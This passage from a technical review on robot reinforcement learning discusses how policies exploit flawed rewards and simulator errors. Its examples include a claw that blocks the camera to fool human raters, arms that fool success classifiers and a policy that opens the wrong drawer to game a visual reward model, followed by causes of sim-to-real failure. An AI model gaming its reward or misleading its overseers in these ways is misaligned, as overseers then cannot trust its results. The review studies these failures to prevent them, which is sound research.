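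As Pan and colleagues made the networks larger, the agents typically earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain network size. In one traffic task, the goal was to shorten commutes, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped it on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway didn't have to slow down, but the stopped car's passengers never arrived.

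Longer training, finer control of actions and better observations also lowered the true reward in the cases where Pan and colleagues tested them. More capability did not always lower the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, which rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks also got better game scores, but some agents exploited a simulator bug that kept the plane from moving.

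*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model of why stronger optimisation can do harm. It writes the reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is true quality, s is an irrelevant feature that also earns reward, and α is the weight on true quality. Suppose α is 0.5 and a robot has two gaits. The good one has q = 0.8 and s = 0.2, and the bad one has q = 0.5 and s = 0.9. Their rewards are 0.5 and 0.7. If the optimiser picks each gait with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. At λ = 1, it picks the bad gait 55% of the time, and at λ = 0.1, 88% of the time.

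If simulator gradients optimise a policy further in the same training time, these results are a reason to expect more exploitation from them. The same reasoning applies to PPO with thousands of simulated robots. Pan and colleagues did not vary the kind of gradient, so their experiments do not show that first-order training increases exploitation other than by being faster.

### Getting stuck instead

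Gradient descent may also stop long before it finds an exploit. *Rethinking Optimization with Differentiable Simulation from a Global Perspective*, by Antonova, Yang and colleagues, maps how the loss changes with the control settings in a range of simulated tasks. When a spoon had to lift a sugar cube out of syrup, the gradients were good, but the loss had many shallow local minima where descent could stop. In a task where a rolling pin had to spread dough, the loss was smooth but almost flat over large areas. When a pan had to flip a pancake, the motion looked realistic, but many gradients pointed the wrong way.

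Their remedy, BO-Leap, combines gradients with global search. It chooses a promising starting point using Bayesian optimisation, which estimates the loss across the whole search space and how uncertain that estimate is at each point. It then samples ten points nearby, averages the best ones and runs gradient descent from the average until progress stalls. After several of these local rounds, it chooses a new starting point.

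With 1,000 optimisation steps, BO-Leap lifted the sugar cube in most runs, while CMA-ES usually failed. On a task that required wrapping a soft rope around a pole, gradient descent from many random starting points was not much better than random search, but BO-Leap wrapped the rope all the way round. BO-Leap was less effective on tasks with poor gradients, such as the pancake task.

Sampling methods also get stuck. In Allen and colleagues' water tasks, CEM often got stuck early while gradient descent kept improving. Antonova and colleagues found that every gradient-based method clearly beat the gradient-free ones on a cart with a three-link pole, a task with 400 control values and a smooth loss. By contrast, *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (Bharadhwaj, Xie and Shkurti, 2020) describes gradient descent on action sequences as prone to local optima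 and alternates it with CEM to avoid them.

A stuck optimiser produces a failed policy rather than a degenerate one. But a flat region that keeps gradient descent from the intended solution may also keep it from exploiting a simulator error. BO-Leap adds global search to get past such regions, so it could find exploits that gradient descent alone would miss. Antonova and colleagues do not report any, and in the examples they show, a lower loss went with a visibly better result.

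### An experiment that would settle it

No published study appears to have compared how many degenerate solutions different optimisers produce with the same simulator and loss. Comparisons usually report only reward. In *Gradient Informed Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), for example, first-order gradients produced higher reward than PPO on the simulated robots Ant and Hopper. The tasks came from Xu and colleagues, whose simulator used the springy contact law that led to trampoline-like jumping in the 2024 contact-model comparison. Some of the extra reward could therefore have come from bouncing on the simulated floor, which the scores alone cannot rule out.

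A direct test could use three simulators with known errors. One would have a springy floor, one an error that raises reward only with exact timing, and one an overflow like the one in Feldt's brake simulator. All optimisers would train the same network from the same starting weights. To separate the effect of derivatives from that of noise, researchers would run first-order and zeroth-order training, each with low and high noise. They would compare results at equal computing time and at equal reward. If first-order training exploited more errors at equal computing time but not at equal reward, the likely reason would be its speed.

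People who did not know which optimiser had produced each motion would judge it against a written description of the task. The researchers would also rerun each policy with the simulator error corrected, to see whether the score depended on the error. A test on a physical robot could not replace these checks, because successful transfer does not rule out that a policy exploits the simulator, as Shu and colleagues point out about a quadruped policy that worked on hardware.

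The experiment would need many more runs than the five per method common in this field. If two optimisers get five runs each and three of the ten policies are degenerate, all three would come from the same optimiser one time in six by chance alone. Reliably distinguishing a 20% rate of degenerate solutions from a 40% rate takes about 80 runs per method. With three simulators and four training settings, that makes 960 runs, or about two weeks on one graphics processor at 20 minutes per run.

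## Degenerate solutions on physical robots

A robot that learns on real hardware can still exploit a loss that leaves something out, although it can't bounce on a floor made of simulated springs or gain energy from an integrator's errors. Its score is also harder to measure. A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a program can calculate the score directly, but a physical robot's score has to come from a sensor, a camera or a person, and any of them can be wrong. Someone also has to put the objects back after each attempt, which can create a shortcut, and real hardware has side effects that nobody planned for.

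Physical robots can also repeat degenerate behaviour they learned in simulation, so where a robot was trained matters as well as where people saw the behaviour.

### The gripper arrived but the cloth did not

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), Singh, Yang and colleagues trained a physical Sawyer arm to drape a cloth over a box. Each attempt started with the gripper holding the cloth above the box. In one version, the reward depended only on the distance between the gripper and a target position, and the policy received no camera images.

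The arm moved its gripper in a straight line to the target and left the box uncovered, because no straight path drapes the cloth over it. The failure was easy to see, but the reward did not reflect it. The robot learned this degenerate solution entirely on hardware, although Singh and colleagues ran the experiment deliberately to show that the task needs a reward based on images.

### Classifiers that judge success

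One way to base a reward on images is to train a classifier, a network that takes a camera image and outputs the probability p that the task is complete. The robot's reward is log p, which is −4.6 when p = 0.01 and almost 0 when p = 0.99.

The classifier learns from example images that cover only a small part of what the camera might see, and its output can be badly wrong on other images. Training is especially sensitive to failures classified as successes, because these errors reward the policy for returning to the same situation. A success classified as a failure only leads the policy to avoid that situation.

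Singh and colleagues compared a fixed classifier with two remedies, VICE and RAQ, on the Sawyer arm. VICE, from *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), keeps retraining the classifier, using images from the robot's attempts as examples of failure. In RAQ, a person periodically views the image with the highest predicted probability of success and says whether the task is complete. Each method started with 80 images of success. The table gives success rates over 10 trials.

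| Source of reward | Mug onto coaster | Cloth over box | Book onto shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| RAQ | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE and RAQ together | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These results are consistent with policies exploiting the fixed classifier, but they do not prove it. Singh and colleagues do not describe what the arm did in the failed runs. VICE, which is designed to prevent exploitation, also scored 0% on the mug task, so a score of zero can have other causes, such as a reward that gives the policy too little guidance.

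A simplified calculation shows why VICE should help. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and images from the policy. If one kind of image makes up a fraction a of the success examples and a fraction b of the policy's images, the best output for it is

p = a / (a + b)

An odd arm position that never appears among the success examples has a = 0, so its score drops to zero once the robot starts using it. The drawback is that VICE also labels the robot's real successes as failures. If the policy's images come to match the success examples exactly, the output for them falls to ½. (The full method also accounts for how probable the policy's actions were.)

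RAQ avoids this drawback by having a person judge a small number of images. Only images with a high predicted probability of success can be false successes, so the person does not need to check the others. In the book task, the person answered 75 questions over about 19,000 time steps and three hours.

### Human supervision in recent work

More recent systems keep people closely involved while the robot learns. According to *Physical AI*, the widely used HIL-SERL system trains a success classifier, then adds examples to correct the classifier's mistakes. *ReF-HIL* (2026) started each of its five tasks on a UR5e arm with 20 successful human demonstrations, and a person corrected the arm with a hand-held controller during training.

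Classifiers still make errors under this supervision. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a low-cost SO-101 arm to push a piece of candy and changed the scene twice during training. They compared the classifier's outputs with a person's confirmations of success, using a measure on which random guessing scores 50%. A fixed classifier fell to about 46%, while one that kept learning from the confirmations finished at about 96%.

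A reward that is no better than guessing has many errors a policy could exploit, but Zhang and colleagues report errors caused by changes in the scene, not by a policy learning to exploit the reward. The measure also counts every unconfirmed image as a failure, including some real successes, so the fixed classifier may have been more accurate than 46%.

The same risk applies to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot commands. *ConRFT* (2025), which fine-tunes such a model on real robots, warns that the gripper might settle in a position that triggers a false success. The paper presents this as a possibility, not as something the robot did.

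### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains the best measurements of an exploited visual reward on a physical robot. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose model that compares video frames of a robot with a written instruction and estimates whether the robot has succeeded.

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned policies in simulation with PPO and then ran them on a physical Franka Research 3 arm without further training. They repeated this with a reward taken from the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer was open. Each row of the table covers 120 trials on the physical arm.

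| Policy | Task completed | Wrong drawer opened, task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Fine-tuned on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Fine-tuned on corrected Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The arm failed by opening the wrong drawer in 29 trials when Robometer provided the reward and in 12 when the reward came from the simulator's record. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 4 to 25 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

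A designer could easily have missed it, because the success rate also rose. Robometer looked accurate in simulation tests too, where it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this dropped to 54%, little better than chance. Overall accuracy stayed high because most failures were of other kinds and easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the increase with a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, the share of each outcome changes according to

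new share ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

where a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Before fine-tuning, the simulated robot succeeded in 17% of attempts, opened the wrong drawer in 14% and failed in other ways in 69%. Suppose the scores for these outcomes are 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2, and β is 0.5 (values chosen for illustration). The new shares are 34%, 25% and 41%. Wrong-drawer openings increase even though they score less than successes, because they score far more than the other failures that they replace. If they scored only 0.2, their share would fall to 10%.

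The corrected version of Robometer lowers that score. It evaluates each attempt on redrawn frames in which every object that the instruction doesn't name is back in its original position, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looks like progress. Redrawing the frames is easy in a simulator, but training on a physical robot would require a reliable way to edit its camera images.

The drawer experiment shows under controlled conditions that exploiting a visual reward can produce the wrong behaviour on a real robot. The policy had already learned the exploit in simulation, so the experiment does not show a robot discovering it on hardware.

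### Shortcuts through the reset

Robot training usually consists of many separate attempts, with a reset after each one. If failure can end an attempt early, a robot may score higher by failing quickly than by trying to succeed. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per time step, and an attempt lasts at most 100 steps but ends early if the robot succeeds or the object falls off the table. A robot that succeeds after 60 steps in 20% of its attempts and runs out of time in the rest loses 92 points on average. Knocking the object off the table at step 10 loses only 10 points. Trying to do the task gives a higher average score only if success earns more than 410 points.

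Robometer's published training recipe similarly penalizes each step and ends an attempt early once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In simulated attempts at the drawer task, Luo and colleagues found that this test would have stopped 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes, so opening the wrong drawer was the more reliable way to end the penalties. Training with the recipe raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 percentage points. They rose by almost as much, 10.9 points, when Robometer simply scored the last frame, so the early ending was probably not the main cause.

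A reset rule can also hide a gap in the loss. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid whose attempts normally ended when its torso dropped too low. When researchers removed this rule, the humanoid immediately fell over and slid forward using its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground.

None of the physical cases that Singh, Luo, Dharna and their colleagues describe involves a robot exploiting resets. People who reset a robot by hand look at the scene after every attempt, so they would probably notice if the robot kept throwing objects on the floor. Automatic resets remove that check. AIhub's *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (2020) describes one form, a second learned controller that moves the robot into unfamiliar situations so that it can practise without manual resets.

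### Circuits that exploited real physics

Experiments with electronic circuits provide the clearest evidence that an optimiser can use physical effects its designer never considered. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment with a chip whose internal connections can be changed by software. An evolutionary algorithm had to configure 100 of the chip's cells to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, without a clock or external components. It tested every candidate on the chip itself and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two signals.

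After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly. Thompson then fixed the outputs of individual cells at constant values to find which mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no wired path to the circuit's output. Fixing the output of one such cell severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggests that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

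The final circuit did its job, and Thompson wanted evolution to use any property of the silicon that helped, so the circuit was not a degenerate solution. But it depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and restoring perfect performance took another 100 generations of evolution. It also made occasional errors outside the 10-degree temperature range it was exposed to during evolution. Thompson did not test a second chip, so the experiment does not show that the circuit could work only on the original.

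Thompson also had to correct for an error in the measuring equipment. The voltage readings for the same square wave differed between the two frequencies, by about 0.7% according to the correction factors in the score. Without this correction, circuits that copied the input to the output scored well enough that the search got stuck on them.

A later circuit did become degenerate. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator that produced a steady 25 kHz signal. One circuit got a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio. It used tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified nearby computers' signals, which happened to be stable during the 2-millisecond measurement. The researchers discovered this when they saw the output's frequency fluctuating rapidly on an oscilloscope.

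Another case in the same collection comes from a fusion reactor in Lausanne. A controller trained with reinforcement learning kept the plasma stable, but its objective did not include the safety of the machine. It used magnetic coils intended for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The reactor's physicists asked the researchers not to use the controller again, and the researchers retrained it without access to those coils.

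A policy could exploit a physical robot's hardware in similar ways. For instance, it might rely on the looseness of one worn joint and fail once that joint is repaired, or overload a motor because the loss has no term for wear.

### Robot stories that happened in simulation

A well-known example of a robot misleading its supervisors involves a claw that was supposed to grasp an object. People compared pairs of video clips, and training favoured the behaviour they preferred. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it were holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

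Dharna and colleagues call this a physical manipulation task, but the claw was almost certainly simulated. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues behind OpenAI's account, describes the robots in its experiments as simulated. The exploit did not depend on simulated physics, though, so a real claw could block a camera in the same way.

*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) includes a video clip of an arm that has to push a green object onto a red marker. The arm moves in a peculiar way and never completes the task, but it fools the classifier, whose output reaches 1.0. The clip is probably simulated, since it closely resembles the simulated pushing task in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, where a fixed classifier also failed. It is also easy to mistake for a hardware result, because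 the article is mainly about physical robots and does not say whether this arm is one.

In other experiments, researchers build the loophole deliberately. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gave a simulated robot a false bonus, based on sensor failures in real legged robots, for hard impacts at high speed. It also gave a simulated arm a region where it could tamper with its reward, and a standard learning method consistently learned to do so once a target had appeared there. These experiments show how an optimiser behaves when given a loophole, but they aren't evidence that physical robots have found one.

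### Why there are few physical cases

Training on hardware is slow, so a policy has fewer chances to find rare exploits. The cloth task took 25,000 time steps, or about four hours. At that pace, the 100 million steps that PPO took in the temporal-logic experiments would last almost two years. If random exploration hit on a certain exploit once in a million steps on average, the exploit would have about a 2.5% chance of appearing during the cloth training but would appear about 100 times in 100 million simulated steps. Taking fewer steps does not protect against exploits that are easy to find, such as the arm ignoring the cloth, which was the most direct way to earn its reward.

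Supervision and wear also limit what a robot can try. Demonstrations keep a policy close to familiar behaviour, where a classifier is more likely to be right. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, software restricted the arms' movements and an operator could take control at any time. Such limits protect the hardware from violent motions and would also block exploits that depend on shaking or repeated impacts.

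The same precautions can hide exploitation. Zhang and colleagues counted any test attempt with human intervention as a failure, so if an operator had stopped an arm that was exploiting the classifier, they would have recorded an ordinary failure. Cases on hardware can also go unpublished, as many simulated ones do. Of the 26 stories that Dharna and colleagues collected, 16 had not been documented before.

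Some cases may escape notice altogether. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studied simulated attempts that a robot's detector had wrongly marked as successful. If such attempts enter a training set, later policies learn to imitate them. The robot's joint measurements could distinguish them from true successes, but only through velocity differences of about one part in a thousand, which real sensors would not detect.

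Published work therefore shows that physical exploitation happens, but not how often. The drawer experiment has controls and repeated trials, while most of the other evidence is single demonstrations and anecdotes.

### What could make exploitation more common

General-purpose reward models could make degenerate solutions more common, because they let robots train with less human effort. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents one that estimates progress from camera images and determines when a task is done, without a separate reward for each task. A blind spot in a shared reward model could affect every robot that trains with it, whereas one in a classifier built for a single task affects one robot or a few. Automatic resets and longer unsupervised runs would increase the risk by giving robots more attempts with fewer people watching.

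Testing a reward model on existing recordings is not enough, as *Physical AI* also cautions, because training takes the robot into situations that the recordings do not cover. Luo and colleagues propose a better check, which needs only a sample of the untrained policy's attempts. Engineers sort the failures by type and compare each type's average score with the scores of the attempts it could replace. A type that scores higher is likely to become more common during training. The check predicted the outcome correctly in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues tried it, but it can't predict a failure that never occurs before training.

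### The missing evidence on differentiable simulators

None of these physical cases came from training through a differentiable simulator. The Sawyer arm, the drawer policies and the fusion controller were trained with reinforcement learning, using Soft Actor-Critic for the arm and PPO for the drawer policies. Both circuits came from evolution. The quadruped did learn to somersault using first-order gradients, but it never ran on hardware.

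This is weak evidence that first-order training is safer. Far fewer policies trained this way have run on physical robots, and a robot that learns directly on hardware can't get first-order gradients of the real physics. A policy trained through a differentiable simulator could still carry an exploit over to a physical robot, as the drawer policies did after training with PPO.

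## How simulator errors become failures on the real robot

The drawer policies behaved the same way on the physical arm as in simulation, and made the same mistake. Many other policies fail on hardware because the real robot responds to commands differently from the simulated one. Every simulator gets some of these responses wrong, and the errors harm an optimised policy more than one picked at random.

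### Why the best policy in simulation disappoints

Part of the reason is statistical. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it simulation optimisation bias. Let J(θ) be the return, or total reward, that a policy with weights θ really earns, and Ĵ(θ) the return it earns in a simulator with slightly wrong parameters. Suppose the errors are fair to each single policy, so that they average to zero over all the simulators the designer might have built. Even then,

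E[max Ĵ(θ)] ≥ max E[Ĵ(θ)] = max J(θ)

where E is the average over those simulators and each maximum is over all policies. The bias is the difference between the left and right sides. To see why it can't be negative, pick any one policy. The highest return in a simulator is at least as high as that policy's return there, so it is also at least as high on average. This holds for every policy, including the one that is really best.

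For example, suppose a designer uses a simulator to compare ten gaits that would each score 100 on the robot. Each simulated score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. A gait picked at random would score 100 on average in simulation, but the gait with the highest simulated score would appear to score about 115, and it would still score 100 on the robot. With 1,000 gaits, the highest simulated score would be about 132.

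All the gaits in this example are equally good, so the simulator's errors affect only the forecast. When the simulator models some gaits better than others, its errors can also lead the designer to choose a worse gait. If there were an eleventh gait that really earned 105 and that the simulator scored without error, at least one of the other ten would score above 105 about 97.5% of the time, so the designer would nearly always reject the best gait.

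In practice, similar gaits have similar errors, which reduces the bias. If all ten gaits share 90% of the error variance, the best one appears to earn only about 105. Averaging over several simulators with different parameters also reduces the bias. With four independent simulators, the best of the ten gaits would appear to earn about 108. Muratore and colleagues prove that the average bias never grows as the number of simulators increases, which is one argument for training in varied simulators.

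These results assume that the range of simulated parameters covers the real robot. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, averaging does not remove the error.

Optimisation also uses up safety margins. A policy trained for speed tends to use all the torque and grip available in simulation, so it has nothing in reserve if the real robot has less. A mediocre policy may never come near those limits, so the same shortfall may not affect it.

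### Motor response

The equation of motion for a single joint contains most of the quantities that simulators get wrong. In a slightly simplified form of the one used by Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, it is

I · α = τ(t − T) − d · ω − f

where α is the joint's angular acceleration, ω its speed, I its inertia, τ the motor torque, T the delay before a command takes effect, d the damping and f the dry friction. A simulator set up only from a robot's design files often takes I from the drawings and leaves out T, d and f.

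Bjelonic and colleagues measured these quantities on several legged robots. They held each robot's body in the air, swung its legs at gradually rising frequencies, and adjusted the simulator until the simulated joint angles matched the recorded ones. Two of the robots, ANYmal and Tytan, are quadrupeds that each weigh a little over 50 kg.

In many simulators, a motor delivers exactly the torque the policy requests, but a real motor has limits on voltage, current and temperature. The current also takes time to build up, and a spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, so less torque is available at high speed (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*). Policies trained with ideal motors tend to be too aggressive or badly timed, and can become unstable on hardware.

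Mechanical losses in the joints can matter more than the electrical response of the motors. Tytan's hip motor followed torque commands with a phase lag of at most 5 degrees up to 25 Hz, the highest frequency the policy could produce, so the electrical side was not the main problem on that robot. ANYmal's joints had a damping of about 5 N·m per rad/s, so a joint turning at 5 rad/s loses about 25 N·m, more than a quarter of its maximum torque of 89 N·m.

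To measure the effect on walking, Bjelonic and colleagues trained ANYmal policies with the same rewards but different motor models. With the policy trained without a motor model, the real robot could turn on the spot, but when commanded to walk forward at 1 m/s, it lost control within about 3 seconds and a crane had to catch it. With the policy trained using the fitted motor model values, the robot walked steadily at about 0.85 m/s.

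A running policy reached about 4 m/s in the fitted simulator but only about 3 m/s on the robot, which otherwise ran as intended. Bjelonic and colleagues traced the shortfall to the battery, which could supply no more than 32 A, a limit the simulator left out.

### Delay

In simulation, a command usually takes effect at the next time step, and the policy's observations are up to date. *Physical AI* approximates the total delay on a real robot as the sum of the times needed for perception, state estimation, running the policy, communication and actuation. Bjelonic and colleagues found a command delay of 7.5 milliseconds on both ANYmal and Tytan. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) reports 3 milliseconds for a different leg design.

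Delays this short can matter because a late correction may push in the wrong direction. Suppose a controller removes a position error x by moving at a speed of k times the error. With a delay T, the error follows

dx/dt = −k · x(t − T)

and it dies out only if kT is less than π/2, or about 1.57. Without a delay, a larger k always removes the error faster, so training in a simulator with no delay favours large values. On a robot with a delay of 7.5 milliseconds, the error starts to oscillate and grow once k exceeds about 210 per second. With a delay of 67 milliseconds, the limit is about 24 per second. A cautious controller with k = 10 would be stable in both cases, while one that training had pushed to k = 100 would work on the first robot and fail on the second.

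When a robot falls, engineers can't easily tell whether an error in the simulated delay, damping or inertia caused it. They can tell these errors apart more easily from a motor's response to commands of different frequencies. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* reports measurements in which an error in damping mainly changed the size of the response to slow commands, an error in inertia changed how quickly the response weakened as commands got faster, and an error in delay changed the timing of the response.

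### Mass and inertia

Designers usually take the mass and inertia of each part from computer drawings. The drawings for Tytan's thigh gave the mass to within 5% but gave an inertia of 0.023 kg·m². Bjelonic and colleagues measured the inertia by letting the leg swing freely and got 0.079 kg·m², which is 240% higher, though with an uncertainty of 0.032. The shin's inertia agreed with the drawings within the measurement error.

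Fitting the simulator to the whole robot gave an even larger discrepancy. One hip joint had an effective inertia of 0.106 kg·m², about four times what Bjelonic and colleagues expected from the motor alone. They attribute the increase to the heavier thigh and to compensation in the motor's software that acts like extra inertia. If the simulator used the lower value, a torque of 10 N·m would accelerate the simulated joint at 400 rad/s² but the real one at only about 94 rad/s². A policy trained in that simulator would be tuned to a leg that swings forward much faster than the real one, so the foot could land late or in the wrong place.

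The same error matters less while the foot is on the ground, because the leg then has to move the whole body. Bjelonic and colleagues calculate that the body contributes 10 to 100 times more than the leg and motor.

Gearing can make a motor's rotor the main source of inertia at a joint. A gearbox with a ratio of N multiplies the rotor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by N². The 99:1 gearbox in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) multiplies it by 9,801. A simulator that models the limbs accurately but leaves out the rotors would therefore omit most of the inertia in such a joint.

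### Friction

Simulated floors often have a fixed friction coefficient, while real friction varies with moisture, wear and texture. If the simulated coefficient is 0.8, a robot can brake at up to 7.8 m/s² before its feet slip. If the real coefficient is 0.6, the limit is 5.9 m/s². A policy trained in simulation to stop as quickly as possible will brake at close to 7.8 m/s² and slip on the real floor, whereas a policy that brakes at 4 m/s² will stop safely on both. The faster policy would work on a real floor with a coefficient of 0.8, so it does not rely on impossible physics.

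The ground also gives way differently. Bao and colleagues warn that policies trained only on rigid, flat floors fail on carpet and grass. (How stiff the simulated contact should be for transfer is a separate question.)

Friction and slack inside the robot affect small movements most. A tiny voltage that produces a tiny motion in a simple motor model may not move a real geared motor at all. In their model of a machine that balances a ball on a tilting plate, Muratore and colleagues accounted for this by setting all voltages below a measured threshold to zero. A policy trained without such a threshold may rely on small corrections that have no effect on the real machine, so the ball drifts until the error is large enough to trigger a bigger command.

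### Sensing

A simulator can give the policy the exact position and speed of every part of the robot. A real robot estimates them from sensors with noise, drift, delays and occasional missing readings. Even joint angles can be slightly wrong. The largest joint-angle offset that Bjelonic and colleagues found on Tytan was 0.028 radians at a knee, which moves the foot, at the end of a 37 cm shin, by about 1 cm.

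The drone experiments in *Back to Newton's Laws* separate sensing errors from the other kinds. A policy that used velocity estimates flew a real drone past obstacles at target speeds of 4, 7 and 10 m/s, ten times at each speed. It reached the goal every time when the velocities came from an external motion-capture system, but less often when they were estimated from an onboard camera and motion sensors, especially at high speed, where such estimates tend to drift. The drone's motors, mass and aerodynamics had not changed, so the poorer velocity estimates are the likely cause.

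A policy trained without velocity input did as well as the one with motion capture. This policy had a memory and could infer its speed from past commands and depth images. If a measurement is unreliable on the real robot, leaving it out of the policy's inputs can therefore be better than training on a perfect version of it.

More detailed sensing can also make transfer harder. In simulated forests with noisy depth images, policies that used 128 × 96-pixel images did better in training than policies that used 16 × 12-pixel images, but they flew more slowly and succeeded less often in tests. *Back to Newton's Laws* suggests that training fitted the high-resolution policies to details that noisy cameras do not reproduce. They also used a different type of network, which may explain part of the difference.

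### A backflip that under-rotated

An error in inertia that barely matters for one motion can ruin another. In *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a model that treats a quadruped as a single rigid body with massless legs. The body's mass and inertia are fixed at those of the whole robot in a normal standing pose. They used PPO, which doesn't use simulator gradients.

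The policy learned a backflip in this model. When Kang and colleagues ran it on a real Unitree Go1, the robot turned too slowly and landed on its back.

They attribute the failure to the robot's extended legs, which give it a higher moment of inertia I than a standing pose because their mass is farther from the axis of rotation. Once the robot is in the air, its angular momentum L is fixed, so it turns at a rate of L/I. If the real inertia were 30% higher than the model's, for example, a push-off that produces a full turn in the model would turn the real robot only 277 degrees in the same time.

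Kang and colleagues then continued training while gradually moving mass from the simulated body to the legs, until the model matched the full robot. The resulting policy completed the backflip in nine of ten trials on the Go1. Its training also included motor delays, realistic motor limits and random variation in friction, the trunk's inertia, motor strength and sensor noise, so the comparison doesn't prove that leg inertia alone caused the failure, although that explanation fits the slow rotation.

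Training on the single-body model harmed an ordinary trot much less than a backflip. When commanded to move forward at 1 m/s, the real robot trotted without falling, but its root-mean-square speed error was 0.53 m/s, compared with 0.28 m/s after training on the full model. A trotting robot can correct its speed at every step, whereas a robot doing a backflip takes off only once and cannot gain angular momentum in the air.

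Errors in dynamics generally matter more when the robot moves fast. Bjelonic and colleagues describe the speed a robot can achieve as a sensitive indicator of the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues cite evidence that restricting a robot arm to slow movements makes transfer more reliable.

### Fast flight with a simple model

A policy can still transfer when the robot moves fast and the model is crude. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics*, trained drone policies with first-order gradients through a point-mass model, which is even simpler than the single-rigid-body model. Without further training, the policies flew real drones through forests at up to 20 m/s, twice the speed of earlier systems trained by imitation.

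Flight suits this approach because a drone in the air touches nothing, so the derivatives contain no jumps from contact. Its thrust and drag also change smoothly with its commands and speed. *Back to Newton's Laws*, the earlier version of the same work, gives this smoothness as the reason training matched PPO's best reward with only about 10% as many samples.

The policy also outputs only a desired acceleration, and a conventional high-frequency flight controller tilts the drone and sets the motor speeds to produce it. The point-mass model leaves out the drone's rotational inertia, but the simulator includes the flight controller's response to each command. The backflip model left out the inertia of the legs and included nothing comparable to make up for it.

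Zhang and colleagues measured how the drone responds to commands, which matters at high speed. They replayed 6 seconds of real flight in the simulator, according to the supplement to *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics*. A command has no effect for 1/15 of a second and then takes effect gradually, with an average total delay of about 0.15 seconds. At 20 m/s, the drone covers 3 metres in that time, so a policy trained without this delay would start to turn too late to avoid a tree.

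They also fitted air drag to one minute of outdoor flight. Above 9 m/s, drag decelerated the drone at more than 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity. Drag matters especially for the policy without velocity input, which relies on it to infer the drone's speed. During training, they varied the drag around the fitted values.

Even in this smooth model, the gradient grew too large over the 150 steps of a training flight. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiplied it by about 0.94 at each backward step, which reduces the influence of an event two seconds after an action to about 16%. They deliberately altered the true gradient of the loss, and the change makes the policy concentrate on nearby obstacles, the only ones the camera can see clearly. In simulated tests, it also sped up training and raised success rates.

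Later work corrects the simulator while the drone is flying. *Learning on the Fly* (2026) learns the difference between predicted and actual motion, then updates the policy through the corrected differentiable simulator. It adapts to an unknown disturbance within 5 seconds. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu et al., 2026) combines real flights with differentiable simulation in a similar loop, which raised a drone's peak speed from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s in about 100 seconds of flying.

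The drone and the backflip differed in robot, task, optimiser and calibration, so comparing them can't show which difference made transfer succeed. But together they show that a model's level of detail is a poor guide to transfer. It matters more whether the model includes the effects the task depends on.

### What carries over to hardware

Whether a degenerate solution survives transfer depends mainly on what it exploits.

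| Solution found in simulation | Usual result on the robot | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits a gap in the loss | The unwanted behaviour survives | Opening the wrong drawer |
| Exploits an error in the simulated physics | The behaviour breaks | Trampoline-like jumping, which failed on simulated hard contact |
| Does the task, but depends on physics that the simulator gets wrong | The robot fails or performs worse | The Go1 backflip and ANYmal's walk without a motor model |
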